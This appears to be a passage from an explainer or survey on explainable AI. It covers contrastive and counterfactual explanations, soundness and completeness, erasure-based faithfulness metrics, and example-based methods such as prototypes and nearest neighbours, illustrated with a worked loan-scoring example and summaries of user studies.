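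Let the median absolute deviation be 6 for income and 5 for debts. For a yes/no feature it is usually zero, so the designer has to choose the cost of a change, here 1. Three single changes would get her the loan:

| Change | New score | Size of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income rises from 34,000 to 37,000 | 30 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Debts fall from 8,000 to 6,000 | 30 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| She lives in another district | 44 | 1.0 |

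The smallest change is to her debts, so the bank tells her, "If you had owed 6,000 euros instead of 8,000, we would have approved your loan."

The answer depends heavily on the scale. If the figure for debts were 3 instead of 5, the size of the second change would be 0.67, and the explanation would be based on her income instead. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that such scales come from the training data and may have little to do with how hard a change would be for the applicant. They also point out that people can't always change one feature at a time. A person who finds a better-paid job may lose credit for length of employment, which wasn't in the explanation. The lender also has to choose the foil. If it offers loans at several interest rates, it could explain how to qualify for the loan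 that earns it the most.

### What people think of contrastive explanations

Comparing outcomes does not help in every situation. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and colleagues gave each of the 698 participants one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a delayed drive, a good or bad medical diagnosis, or a good or bad film recommendation. Participants then ranked six explanations. One listed all the causes, and another was counterfactual. A third compared the person with someone who had the opposite outcome, and a fourth compared the person with their own past. The last two pointed to similar people with the same outcome, one briefly and one in detail.

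The full list did best overall, but two of the contrastive explanations did better for the refused loan. For the delayed drive, a comparison with the person's usual journey did about as well as the full list. Of the 77 participants who commented on comparisons, 13 disliked all of them, 14 disliked being compared with other people, and 17 liked being compared with people similar to themselves. Participants found it easier to pick out the important information in the counterfactual, but felt that the full list helped them understand the decision better. These results are all participants' impressions, and the study did not test what they had understood.

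In Winikoff's experiment, one group saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations and one saw none. It covered three scenarios with a robot making pancakes and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those from people who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. The two groups that saw explanations did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality or level of detail.

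On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.04). However, neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who saw no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who saw a full one. The machines behaved sensibly throughout, so the higher trust was harmless, but the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a faulty machine.

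Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate explanations of a robot's route. Adding a reason for a move, such as that it led to the shortest route, raised understanding and trust. Describing only the critical moves lowered both, although it saved time. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, tested explanations for smart homes on 17 people, who preferred plain causes when they were in a hurry and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem.

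The size of the change also poorly predicts how people rate a counterfactual. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Seven standard metrics, including the number of features changed and the distance from the original input, were generally only weakly related to the ratings. Combining the metrics did not reliably improve predictions. With at most 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, but a metric would need to be strongly related to the ratings to replace human judgement.

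### Causes that both outcomes share

In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the drone's battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. The foil, or alternative outcome, was that the drone charged on the spot. The contrastive explanation was that the drone was not at the charging station. It left out the low battery, which would also have been a reason to charge on the spot.

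If the battery is full but the sensor is broken, an engineer has to find the drone's false belief that it needs to charge, and the contrastive explanation omits it. Winikoff's software also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that anyone who asks about one action found the previous ones unsurprising. But an engineer may not have noticed the previous actions. If the user doesn't name a foil, the software combines the explanations for every possible foil. This restores some of the omitted causes, but not those that the fact shares with all the foils.

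The loan explanation leaves out the postcode in the same way. The postcode lowers the woman's score by 20 points whether she owes 8,000 euros or 6,000, so it applies to both the refusal and the imagined approval. The bank's sentence about her debts is true, but she was only 6 points short. Without the postcode penalty, she would have got the loan with 14 points to spare.

The same 20-point penalty, which her explanation leaves out, does appear in the explanation for a weaker applicant. Suppose a man in her district earns 33,000 euros and owes 13,000, which gives him a score of 7. To reach 30 by reducing his debts alone, he would have to pay off about 7,700 euros, a change of size 1.53. Living elsewhere and owing 1,000 euros less is a smaller change, of size 1.2, so his explanation mentions the district.

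Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations for a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each of five students, the explanation described changes to these inputs that would have led to an average prediction. For the two black students, the changes were a higher exam score and being white. The explanations for the three white students mentioned only the exam score, although race was an input for them as well. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

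More explanations of this kind would not necessarily solve the problem. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between sufficient and necessary reasons, and finds that nearly all existing methods give one type of sufficient reason for individual cases. The woman learns that owing less would be sufficient to get her the loan, but not which other changes would also be sufficient.

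The changeability goal, which favours changes that people can make, can also hide a forbidden factor. Trapp and colleagues generally discard any change outside the user's control, which makes sense for someone trying to turn off a lamp. Barocas and colleagues warn that in lending, a focus on easy changes could conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and mislead applicants into thinking they controlled the outcome.

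Barocas and colleagues contrast this with US credit law, which requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. One officially suggested method compares an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose those people earn 35,000 euros, owe 13,000 and live in other districts, which gives them a score of 31. Compared with them, the woman loses 2 points on income and 20 on district but gains 15 on debts. The lender would now list her district as the first reason and would not list her debts. They add that it is unclear whether lenders use this method.

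### Taking the foil from the intended behaviour

An auditor who suspects that the postcode influenced a refusal can choose a foil that exposes it. For example, the auditor can ask, "Why did the bank refuse her but approve someone with the same income and debts two streets away?" The two applicants then differ only in postcode. An auditor with no particular suspicion can ask, "Why did the model refuse her, rather than do what the bank's lending rule requires?"

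Suppose the rule is the same formula without the district penalty. It gives the woman 44 points and approves her. The model and the rule treat income and debts identically, so the explanation leaves them out and cites only the postcode. Leaving them out now helps the auditor, because the rule is the intended behaviour.

The method misses differences between the model and the rule when both lead to the same decision. If another applicant from her district earns 30,000 euros and owes 15,000, the rule gives him 15 points and the model −5. Both scores mean refusal, so there is no unexpected outcome to ask about, even though the model has lowered his score because of his address. The auditor would have to compare the scores as well as the decisions.

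Comparing a model's decision with the one it should have made requires a rule that determines the right decision. "Do not use ethnicity" forbids a reason without settling whether a particular applicant should get a loan, so it doesn't supply a foil (the outcome to compare against). Banks often train a model because nobody can write down a complete rule for deciding who gets a loan.

Even a complete rule may have the same fault as the model. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) describes an explanation that never mentions gender but applies only to men, because the features it cites stand in for gender. If the bank's written rule uses the same features, it will agree with the model, and comparing the two will not reveal the discrimination.

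In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness setting* (2023), Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues use counterfactuals to look for inputs that stand in for a sensitive trait such as gender. They take people from a disadvantaged group whom the model has rejected and generate altered profiles that it would accept. A separate classifier then predicts the sensitive trait from each altered profile. If the changes that get women accepted also lead the classifier to predict that they are men, the model may be favouring men without using gender as an input. This check depends on the pattern across many cases. Wachter and colleagues likewise expected large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

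## How much an explanation can leave out

The bank's sentence about the woman's debts was true but left out the 20 points she lost for her postcode, so it was sound but incomplete. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed these two terms from formal logic in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, using soundness to mean "nothing but the truth" and completeness to mean "the whole truth".

A designer can lower soundness or completeness without changing the other. If a system adds up weighted features and the designer explains it with a few simple rules, soundness falls because the system contains no such rules. If a music recommender relies on 15 listeners with similar tastes and the designer shows only five of them, completeness falls, but soundness does not, because the recommender does use those five.

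### An early test with a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues built a recommender of this kind. It found artists through similar listeners and then picked songs with 100 decision trees, each of which ran a series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo. The researchers explained it on paper in four ways:

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
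| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | No |
| High | Low | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | A single test on one feature | 15 | Yes |

Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight songs and said why they thought the recommender had picked each one. The researchers subtracted the number of wrong statements from the number of right ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10. People with the fullest explanations got three of the four best scores, although the researchers had expected the medium explanations to offer the best balance. People with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores, perhaps because the complicated trees took up most of their attention.

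The three lowest trust ratings came from people who saw the oversimplified song explanations. One of them could not understand why loudness kept coming up and nothing else did. Their distrust was justified, but they also wrongly rated the explanations as incomplete. Participants in general hardly distinguished accuracy from coverage, and their ratings for the two differed by an average of 1.5 points on a 21-point scale.

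A study this small proves very little. Three groups had four members and the medium group had five. Even if the explanations had made no difference, some group would take at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time. The fullest explanations also contained more of everything, so the scores can't show which part helped.

### Seeing the whole model

A linear model is one of the few kinds of model whose complete explanation fits on a screen, because it only multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used linear models to study how people use complete explanations. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and people with different versions of the model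 almost always saw the same predicted price. The researchers varied whether the model used all eight facts or only two (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and whether people could see its weights.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed it no more closely than people who had an eight-feature model with hidden weights followed theirs, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate.

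Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat had. The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both models priced far too high as a result. People who could see the models' weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The number of features seemed to make little difference. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

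Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons for this. People had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who knew the weights guessed a high figure and may have stayed close to it. Or the numbers on the screen may have distracted them from how unusual the flat was. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, but once again people who saw the weights corrected it less. No significant difference remained when a warning pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms, which makes distraction the better explanation.

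The participants were pricing flats, not auditing a model. The researchers were closer to auditors when they designed the test flat, which was easy because they could see from the weights where the model would go wrong. A complete explanation can evidently help someone looking for faults in the model and still hinder someone judging a single case.

Later findings on longer explanations are mixed and mostly concern trust and effort. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that programmers trusted their tools more with full explanations than with none. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 100-person study in which larger explanations made people slower and less satisfied. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which deals with breast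 cancer care, warns that too much detail can add to mental effort. None of these findings shows whether longer explanations help people detect more faults.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested soundness in controlled steps. Their 200 participants looked at wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Coloured shading marked the stretch that decided the class. For some participants it was in the right place, and for others the researchers moved it sideways so that it only partly overlapped the right stretch. This lowers completeness as well as soundness, because part of the decisive stretch loses its shading. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines:

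| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Correct predictions | Could name the AI's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap could be chance, but at 70% overlap the explanation gave almost no benefit. Even with perfectly placed shading, many people did little better than guessing.

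### Noticing that something is missing

A reader who notices that a reason is missing can ask for it. Korman and Khemlani, in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, proposed that people judge whether an explanation is complete by trying to fit it into a single mental picture of what happened. A chain of causes fits easily, as when being outside made you breathe in pollen and the pollen made you sneeze. Two separate causes of one effect need two pictures, such as one in which being outside made you sneeze and another in which a cold did.

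In their second experiment, 50 people rated explanations of invented things, such as a factory machine called a Zindo, from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). Although every explanation contained two statements, chains averaged 3.26, explanations with two separate causes of one effect averaged 2.83, and those with one cause of two effects averaged 2.64. According to *New theory on explanatory completeness*, a summary of the pair's later experiments, an unspecified causal link anywhere in an explanation also forces people to keep several pictures in mind and makes the explanation seem less complete.

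If the theory is right, people will notice a missing step in a causal chain but may easily overlook a missing cause that acted alongside the chain. "Her debts led to missed payments, and the missed payments led to the refusal" has no missing step, and nothing in it suggests that her postcode also counted. A list of feature scores might seem less complete than this sentence even if it covered far more of the model. This is only a prediction, because nobody in these experiments judged explanations of AI.

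People also believe they know how things work in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They often discover their mistake only when they have to explain something step by step. Korman and Khemlani mention early research in which people explaining a sewing machine alternated between feeling that they understood it and feeling that they needed to know more.

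The experiment with the wavy lines did not test this illusion directly, but its results are similar. Of the people shown the least accurate shading, 37% said they understood how the AI worked, although only 2 of the 48 could name its rule and none got more than 75% of the predictions right. People's ratings of the explanation were weakly to moderately related to how well they predicted when the shading was perfectly placed, but this relation mostly vanished when it was misplaced, so their confidence was the least informative about their performance when the explanation was bad.

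Readers may also fill gaps with guesses. All 17 participants in the music study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. Highlighting might make omissions harder to notice by directing attention elsewhere, but the evidence is unclear. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether an image classifier would recognise a cat or a horse. Those who saw heat maps of the important regions were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others. The maps led people to mention features that a map can highlight, but the researchers could not tell whether the maps also drew attention away from properties that they usually can't highlight.

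### Three true reasons and a forbidden one

Suppose another bank uses a model that adds up ten contributions and refuses any applicant whose total exceeds 1.2. The bank has forbidden the use of postcodes, but the model learned to use them anyway. One applicant has these contributions, where a plus sign counts towards refusal:

| Factor | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Income | −1.2 |
| Debt | +0.9 |
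| Missed payments | +0.8 |
| Postcode | +0.5 |
| Six other factors, +0.1 each | +0.6 |
| Total | 1.6 |

The total is above 1.2, so the model refuses the loan. The bank's software reports the three largest contributions, giving the explanation "Your income counted in your favour, but your debts and missed payments counted against you." All of this is true. Ignoring the signs, the ten contributions add up to 4.0 and the three reported ones to 2.9, so the explanation covers 72.5% of the weight. But it leaves out the postcode. Without the postcode's contribution, the total would have been 1.1 and the applicant would have got the loan.

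Raising the required coverage to 80% would include the postcode here, but no fixed percentage is safe. If the debt had contributed 0.55 instead of 0.9, the total would be 1.25, and any of the six smallest factors could have changed the decision with less than 3% of the weight. Listing only the factors that counted against the applicant would also include the postcode, which ranks third among them, unless the bank gave only two reasons.

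The postcode stands out because the bank has forbidden its use, which cannot be calculated from the weights alone. Removing it would have reversed the refusal, but so would removing the debt, the missed payments, or the six small factors together. An explanation can therefore cover most of the weight and still leave out what matters most to someone checking the model.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested a similar omission on people who knew the subject. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and then produced explanations of it as if-then rules. Forty-seven law students first named race and gender as the main factors such a model should not use, and past jail terms and missed court dates as the main ones it should. Forty-one of them then saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the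 model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's real rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the approved factors | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the approved factors | 98.2% | 88% |

Agreement is the share of defendants for whom the explanation's rules gave the same verdict as the model. Each group had only about ten people, but the differences are very large, and the participants' comments confirm that they were looking for race and gender. The explanation with only the approved factors was unsound as well as incomplete, because it cited past jail terms and missed court dates, which the model did not use. The explanation with none of the four factors is closer to a plain omission, and it still persuaded 70%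 of its group.

These explanations could leave out race and gender and still match the model's decisions because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match a model perfectly without mentioning a forbidden factor that the model uses. In the simplest case, a permitted feature always has the same value as a forbidden one, so a rule based on either gives the same results.

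### Testing an explanation by erasure

Researchers also check explanations by erasing parts of the input and running the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmarks for models that process text, defined two widely used measures:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the full text, r is the set of words that the explanation selects, and m is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Comprehensiveness is high if removing the selected words makes the model much less confident. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because a low value means that the model stays confident when it sees only the selected words. If a method ranks words instead of selecting them, the researchers erase or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results.

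On film reviews, the words that LIME ranked highest scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness (higher is better) and 0.093 for sufficiency (lower is better). Randomly ranked words did much worse, scoring 0.058 and 0.330. Rankings based on attention, a set of weights inside the model, agreed better than LIME's with the words that people had marked as important, but scored lower on comprehensiveness. They were therefore more plausible but, by this measure, less faithful.

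Both measures can miss the forbidden postcode. For the loan model, let m be the total score, and let erasing a factor set its contribution to zero:

| Reasons given | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score from them alone | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, debt, missed payments | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Debt, missed payments | −0.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.1 |

The three-reason explanation does badly on sufficiency. Its reasons add up to only 0.5, which would have meant approval, so a tester would know that something is missing. But if the bank drops income from the list, the explanation passes both tests. Debt and missed payments are enough for a refusal on their own, and without them the model approves the loan. The explanation is now shorter and scores better, but it still omits the postcode. Comprehensiveness in this sense therefore shows that the selected reasons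 made a difference, but not that the explanation is complete, because other reasons may have made a difference too.

The measures also have technical weaknesses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that erasing words can produce text unlike the model's training data, remove context that the remaining words depend on, and test only one way an answer can depend on an explanation. The model's confidence may then fall because the text is unusual rather than because the missing words mattered. Some researchers reduce the problem by blurring the numbers that represent a word inside the model instead of deleting the word, and others rescale the scores to compare different models.

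A developer can also exploit this strangeness. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects when words have been erased from a text and then changes the model's output. On one set of medical articles, it raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly ranked words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's accuracy on ordinary texts. DeYoung and colleagues had not claimed that their measures were the best available.

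### Reporting what the explanation leaves out

One remedy is to state how much the explanation leaves out. The bank could add to its three reasons, "Seven other factors make up 27.5% of the weight. Together they added 1.1 towards refusal, and without them we would have approved the loan." The percentage alone sounds harmless, but knowing that these factors changed the decision gives the applicant good reason to ask what they were.

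The bank needs to give both figures. If it cited only debt and missed payments, the omitted factors would add up to just −0.1, because the applicant's income almost cancels out the postcode and the six small factors. Without the percentage, which would be 57.5%, readers might conclude that nothing important is missing.

Readers also need a way to see what an explanation leaves out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, so that they wouldn't distract people judging a case. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of their law students query the bail model, for example about how it treated defendants of different races. Only one still trusted it, but six people are too few for a reliable estimate.

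A more direct remedy is to always report factors, however small their weight, if they are named in the specification, which is the developers' or users' written statement of the intended behaviour. For the loan, the report would include the line "Postcode: added 0.5 towards refusal; without it, we would have approved the loan." It should also list forbidden factors that had no effect, because if it omits one, a reader can't tell whether the bank tested it and found no effect or never tested it.

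Several methods can supply such lines. *ReasonX* (2026) uses contrastive explanations to check whether a sensitive feature had to change. In one test, sex had the largest effect, followed by age, while changing race alone never altered a prediction. *NoMatterXAI* (2024) produces statements about how often a text classifier's decision stayed the same when the software swapped words such as "he" and "she". Such a figure can show a pattern across many inputs, but it can't show whether the factor affected a particular applicant's case.

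These checks work only for factors that somebody thought to name. The line for postcode will show zero if the model relies instead on features that stand in for it. Someone writing rules for a classifier of wolves and huskies would probably not think to forbid the use of snow, so a report on the named factors would have shown no problem, and someone would still have to examine the unnamed ones.

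## Similar and typical cases as explanations

An example-based explanation shows whole cases, such as photographs of wolves in snow, without identifying any factors. The reader has to work out what those cases have in common with the one being explained.

### Choosing the examples

What a reader can learn from an example depends on how the software chose it. The most common choice is the nearest neighbours, which are the training items most similar to the case. Software can measure similarity on the inputs, but Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of these methods, warn that this tells people more about the data than about the model. Many methods therefore compare the numbers that the model computes from each input. In a neural network, they usually take the numbers h from the last layer before the answer:

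distance(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

The bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The two approaches can pick different people. Take the bank that scored applicants as 2 × income − 3 × debts − 20 × district and approved anyone with at least 30. Suppose its model first computes two numbers, one for income and debts together and one for the district, and then adds them. Income and debts are in thousands of euros:

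| | Income | Debts | Penalised district | Model's two numbers | Distance from her on inputs | Distance from her in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The woman | 34 | 8 | Yes | 44, −20 | – | – |
| Applicant A | 34 | 9 | No | 41, 0 | 1.4 | 20.2 |
| Applicant B | 40 | 12 | Yes | 44, −20 | 7.2 | 0 |

A's inputs are much closer to hers. But the model computes identical numbers for her and B, so B is the neighbour that reflects how the model works.

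Other methods look for the training items that most influenced the output. The direct test is to remove an item, train the model again and see what changes, but repeating this for every item would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training item, t is the case to explain, and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss on a case changes with small changes in the model's parameters. H measures how sharply the loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. A negative result means giving z more weight in training would reduce the loss on t.

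Items that the model fits badly get more influence, so a few odd or mislabelled ones can dominate. The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex loss. This is generally untrue of deep networks, and researchers disagree about what the formula measures in them. Poché and colleagues consider influential items more relevant to the model than similar ones but harder to interpret, and call for user studies.

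Prototypes are cases typical of a whole dataset or class. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that prototypes rarely convey a complicated dataset by themselves. It adds criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes fail to represent.

### Finding prototypes and criticisms step by step

Their algorithm, MMD-critic, looks for a small set of prototypes that resembles the full dataset as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

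MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here, z denotes the m prototypes, x denotes the n data points, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and near 0 for very different ones. The terms are the average similarity among the prototypes, twice the average similarity between the prototypes and the data, and the average similarity among the data. Good prototypes are therefore close to many data points but not to each other. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes a search that starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the point that lowers MMD² the most.

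Suppose seven past applicants owe 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 14 thousand euros. Let the similarity k be 2 to the power of −d², where d is the difference between two debts in thousands. The similarity is then 0.5 for a difference of 1, 0.0625 for a difference of 2 and practically zero for a difference of 4 or more. The applicant who owes 2 thousand has a total similarity to all seven applicants, including themselves, of 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2. The totals for all seven add up to 11.25, so the last term of the formula is always 11.25/49, or 0.230.

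| Candidate's debt | Total similarity | MMD² as the only prototype | MMD² alongside 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0.658 | Already chosen |
| 8 | 2 | 0.658 | 0.158 |
| 7 or 9 | 1.56 | 0.783 | 0.221 |
| 1 or 3 | 1.56 | 0.783 | 0.471 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.944 | 0.301 |

The applicants who owe 2 and 8 tie for first place, and the software picks the one who owes 2. It then adds 8, which represents the other cluster. Adding 1 or 3 would help much less because 2 already represents them. If the designer asked for two prototypes, the search stops here.

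To find criticisms, the algorithm calculates at each remaining point how far the data and the prototypes disagree:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

For the applicant who owes 14, this difference is 1/7 − 0 = 0.143. For each of those who owe 1, 3, 7 and 9, it is 0.223 − 0.25 = −0.027. The algorithm picks the applicant whose value is furthest from zero, so the one who owes 14 is the criticism. When it picks several criticisms, it also adds the logarithm of the determinant of the table of similarities among them, which rewards variety. For two criticisms with similarity k, this term equals ln(1 − k²), which is zero if k is 0, −0.29 if k is 0.5, and falls without limit as the two become identical.

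In a small pilot by Kim and colleagues, participants sorted new items most accurately when they saw both prototypes and criticisms, according to *SAMOSA* (2025).

This calculation didn't use the bank's model, so the result describes only the applicants. To check the model, someone can run it on the prototypes and criticisms and see where it goes wrong. Another option is to calculate the similarities from the model's own numbers.

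### An experiment in which examples helped

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while they used an AI's advice. Half judged from a short profile whether a person earned over $50,000, and half guessed which of five professions a biography described. Each participant first answered 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the AI's answer and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was LIME's feature scores. For the other eight, it was two similar people from the training data, each shown with the true answer and the AI's answer. The researchers picked the cases so that the AI was right on 10 of the 16.

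| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | With feature scores | With examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With examples, people did better than they had alone and better than the AI, which is rare in such experiments. They couldn't have achieved this by copying the nearest neighbour's true answer, which would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for biographies. The improvement over working alone was clearer for biographies (p = 0.04) than for income (p = 0.07).

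The two kinds of explanation differed most when the AI was wrong. Each was on screen for 78 such cases. People had got 31 of the feature-score cases right by themselves, but got only 16 right once they saw the AI's answer and the scores. With examples, the number went from 38 to 34. Chen and colleagues also counted how the AI had done on the two neighbours, and their counts show where the benefit came from:

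| AI's answers on the two neighbours | Cases where the AI was wrong | Right alone | Right with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 13 | 9 |

People improved only when the AI had also been wrong on both neighbours. This was a reliable warning sign, since it never occurred in the 130 cases where the AI was right. In the other two rows, people did worse than they had alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing the AI's record on similar cases. A sentence such as "The AI got the two most similar cases wrong" might have helped nearly as much, but no group was shown one.

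The recordings suggest that people also used the examples themselves. One participant first thought a biography was a psychologist's, then noticed that it shared an organisation with one of the neighbours, worked out that this was a book club connected with teaching, and switched to "teacher". Others checked whether the neighbours were really similar and discounted those that differed in something important. People can make such comparisons without putting a number on any feature. When they were shown feature scores, they argued about the numbers and sometimes rejected a correct answer because a weight looked slightly off. Coloured words also caught people's attention before they had formed a view, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less".

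Chen and colleagues treat their numbers as exploratory. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them more careful than usual. They also didn't know which explanation helped them more. Eleven preferred the feature scores, but seven of those did better with examples.

### Experiments in which examples misled people

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports a larger experiment that found both a benefit and a drawback. The 274 participants identified birds in 12 photographs with the help of a reference picture of each species. They named a species, saw the AI's suggestion, which was right for seven of the photographs, and could then change their answer. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw highlighted regions of the photograph, two similar training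 photographs, or those two photographs with highlighting.

| | Suggestion only | Highlights | Examples | Highlighted examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before the suggestion | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Final accuracy | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Own answer wrong, AI right: took the AI's answer | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Own answer right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

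The last two rows show relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, averaged over participants. The two groups that saw examples, combined, accepted correct advice more often than the group that saw only highlights, but they also abandoned more of their own correct answers than people who saw only the suggestion. No kind of explanation clearly improved on showing the suggestion alone.

Casolin and colleagues warn that convincing examples can mislead people. When a classifier misidentifies a bird's species, the nearest neighbours are often photographs of the wrong species that closely resemble the bird, so they look like strong evidence for the wrong answer. In an earlier experiment that Casolin and colleagues cite, such examples misled bird experts more than other people, so expertise may not protect against this.

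Casolin and colleagues did not show participants the neighbours' true labels or the AI's answers on them, because highlights don't include this information and the comparison would have been unfair. Their participants therefore never saw the warning that had helped in the income and biography tasks, so the two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. They also differed in the kind of data and in the participants.

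An earlier and much larger study, Wang and Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), had results less favourable to examples. Wang and Yin asked 782 participants whether defendants would reoffend and 561 whether a patch of forest was mainly spruce or fir. Each person judged 32 cases before and after seeing the AI's prediction, with either no explanation or one of four kinds. The results depended heavily on how much people knew about the subject. Casolin and colleagues report that feature-based explanations helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, while examples did not.

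The choice of examples may again be the reason. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin showed only examples that the AI had got right, one from the predicted class and one from another. So people never saw the AI fail on a similar case, and the examples may not have been consistently similar. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same people both kinds of examples.

Highlighting parts of an example may make people slightly more willing to accept a wrong label. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, showed 163 people 24 photographs that a classifier had labelled wrongly. Each came with a similar training photograph, with or without boxes marking the important region in both pictures. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct. In one of the two sets of photographs,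 they gave the wrong labels of ambiguous pictures an average rating of 3.04 with the boxes and 2.83 without them.

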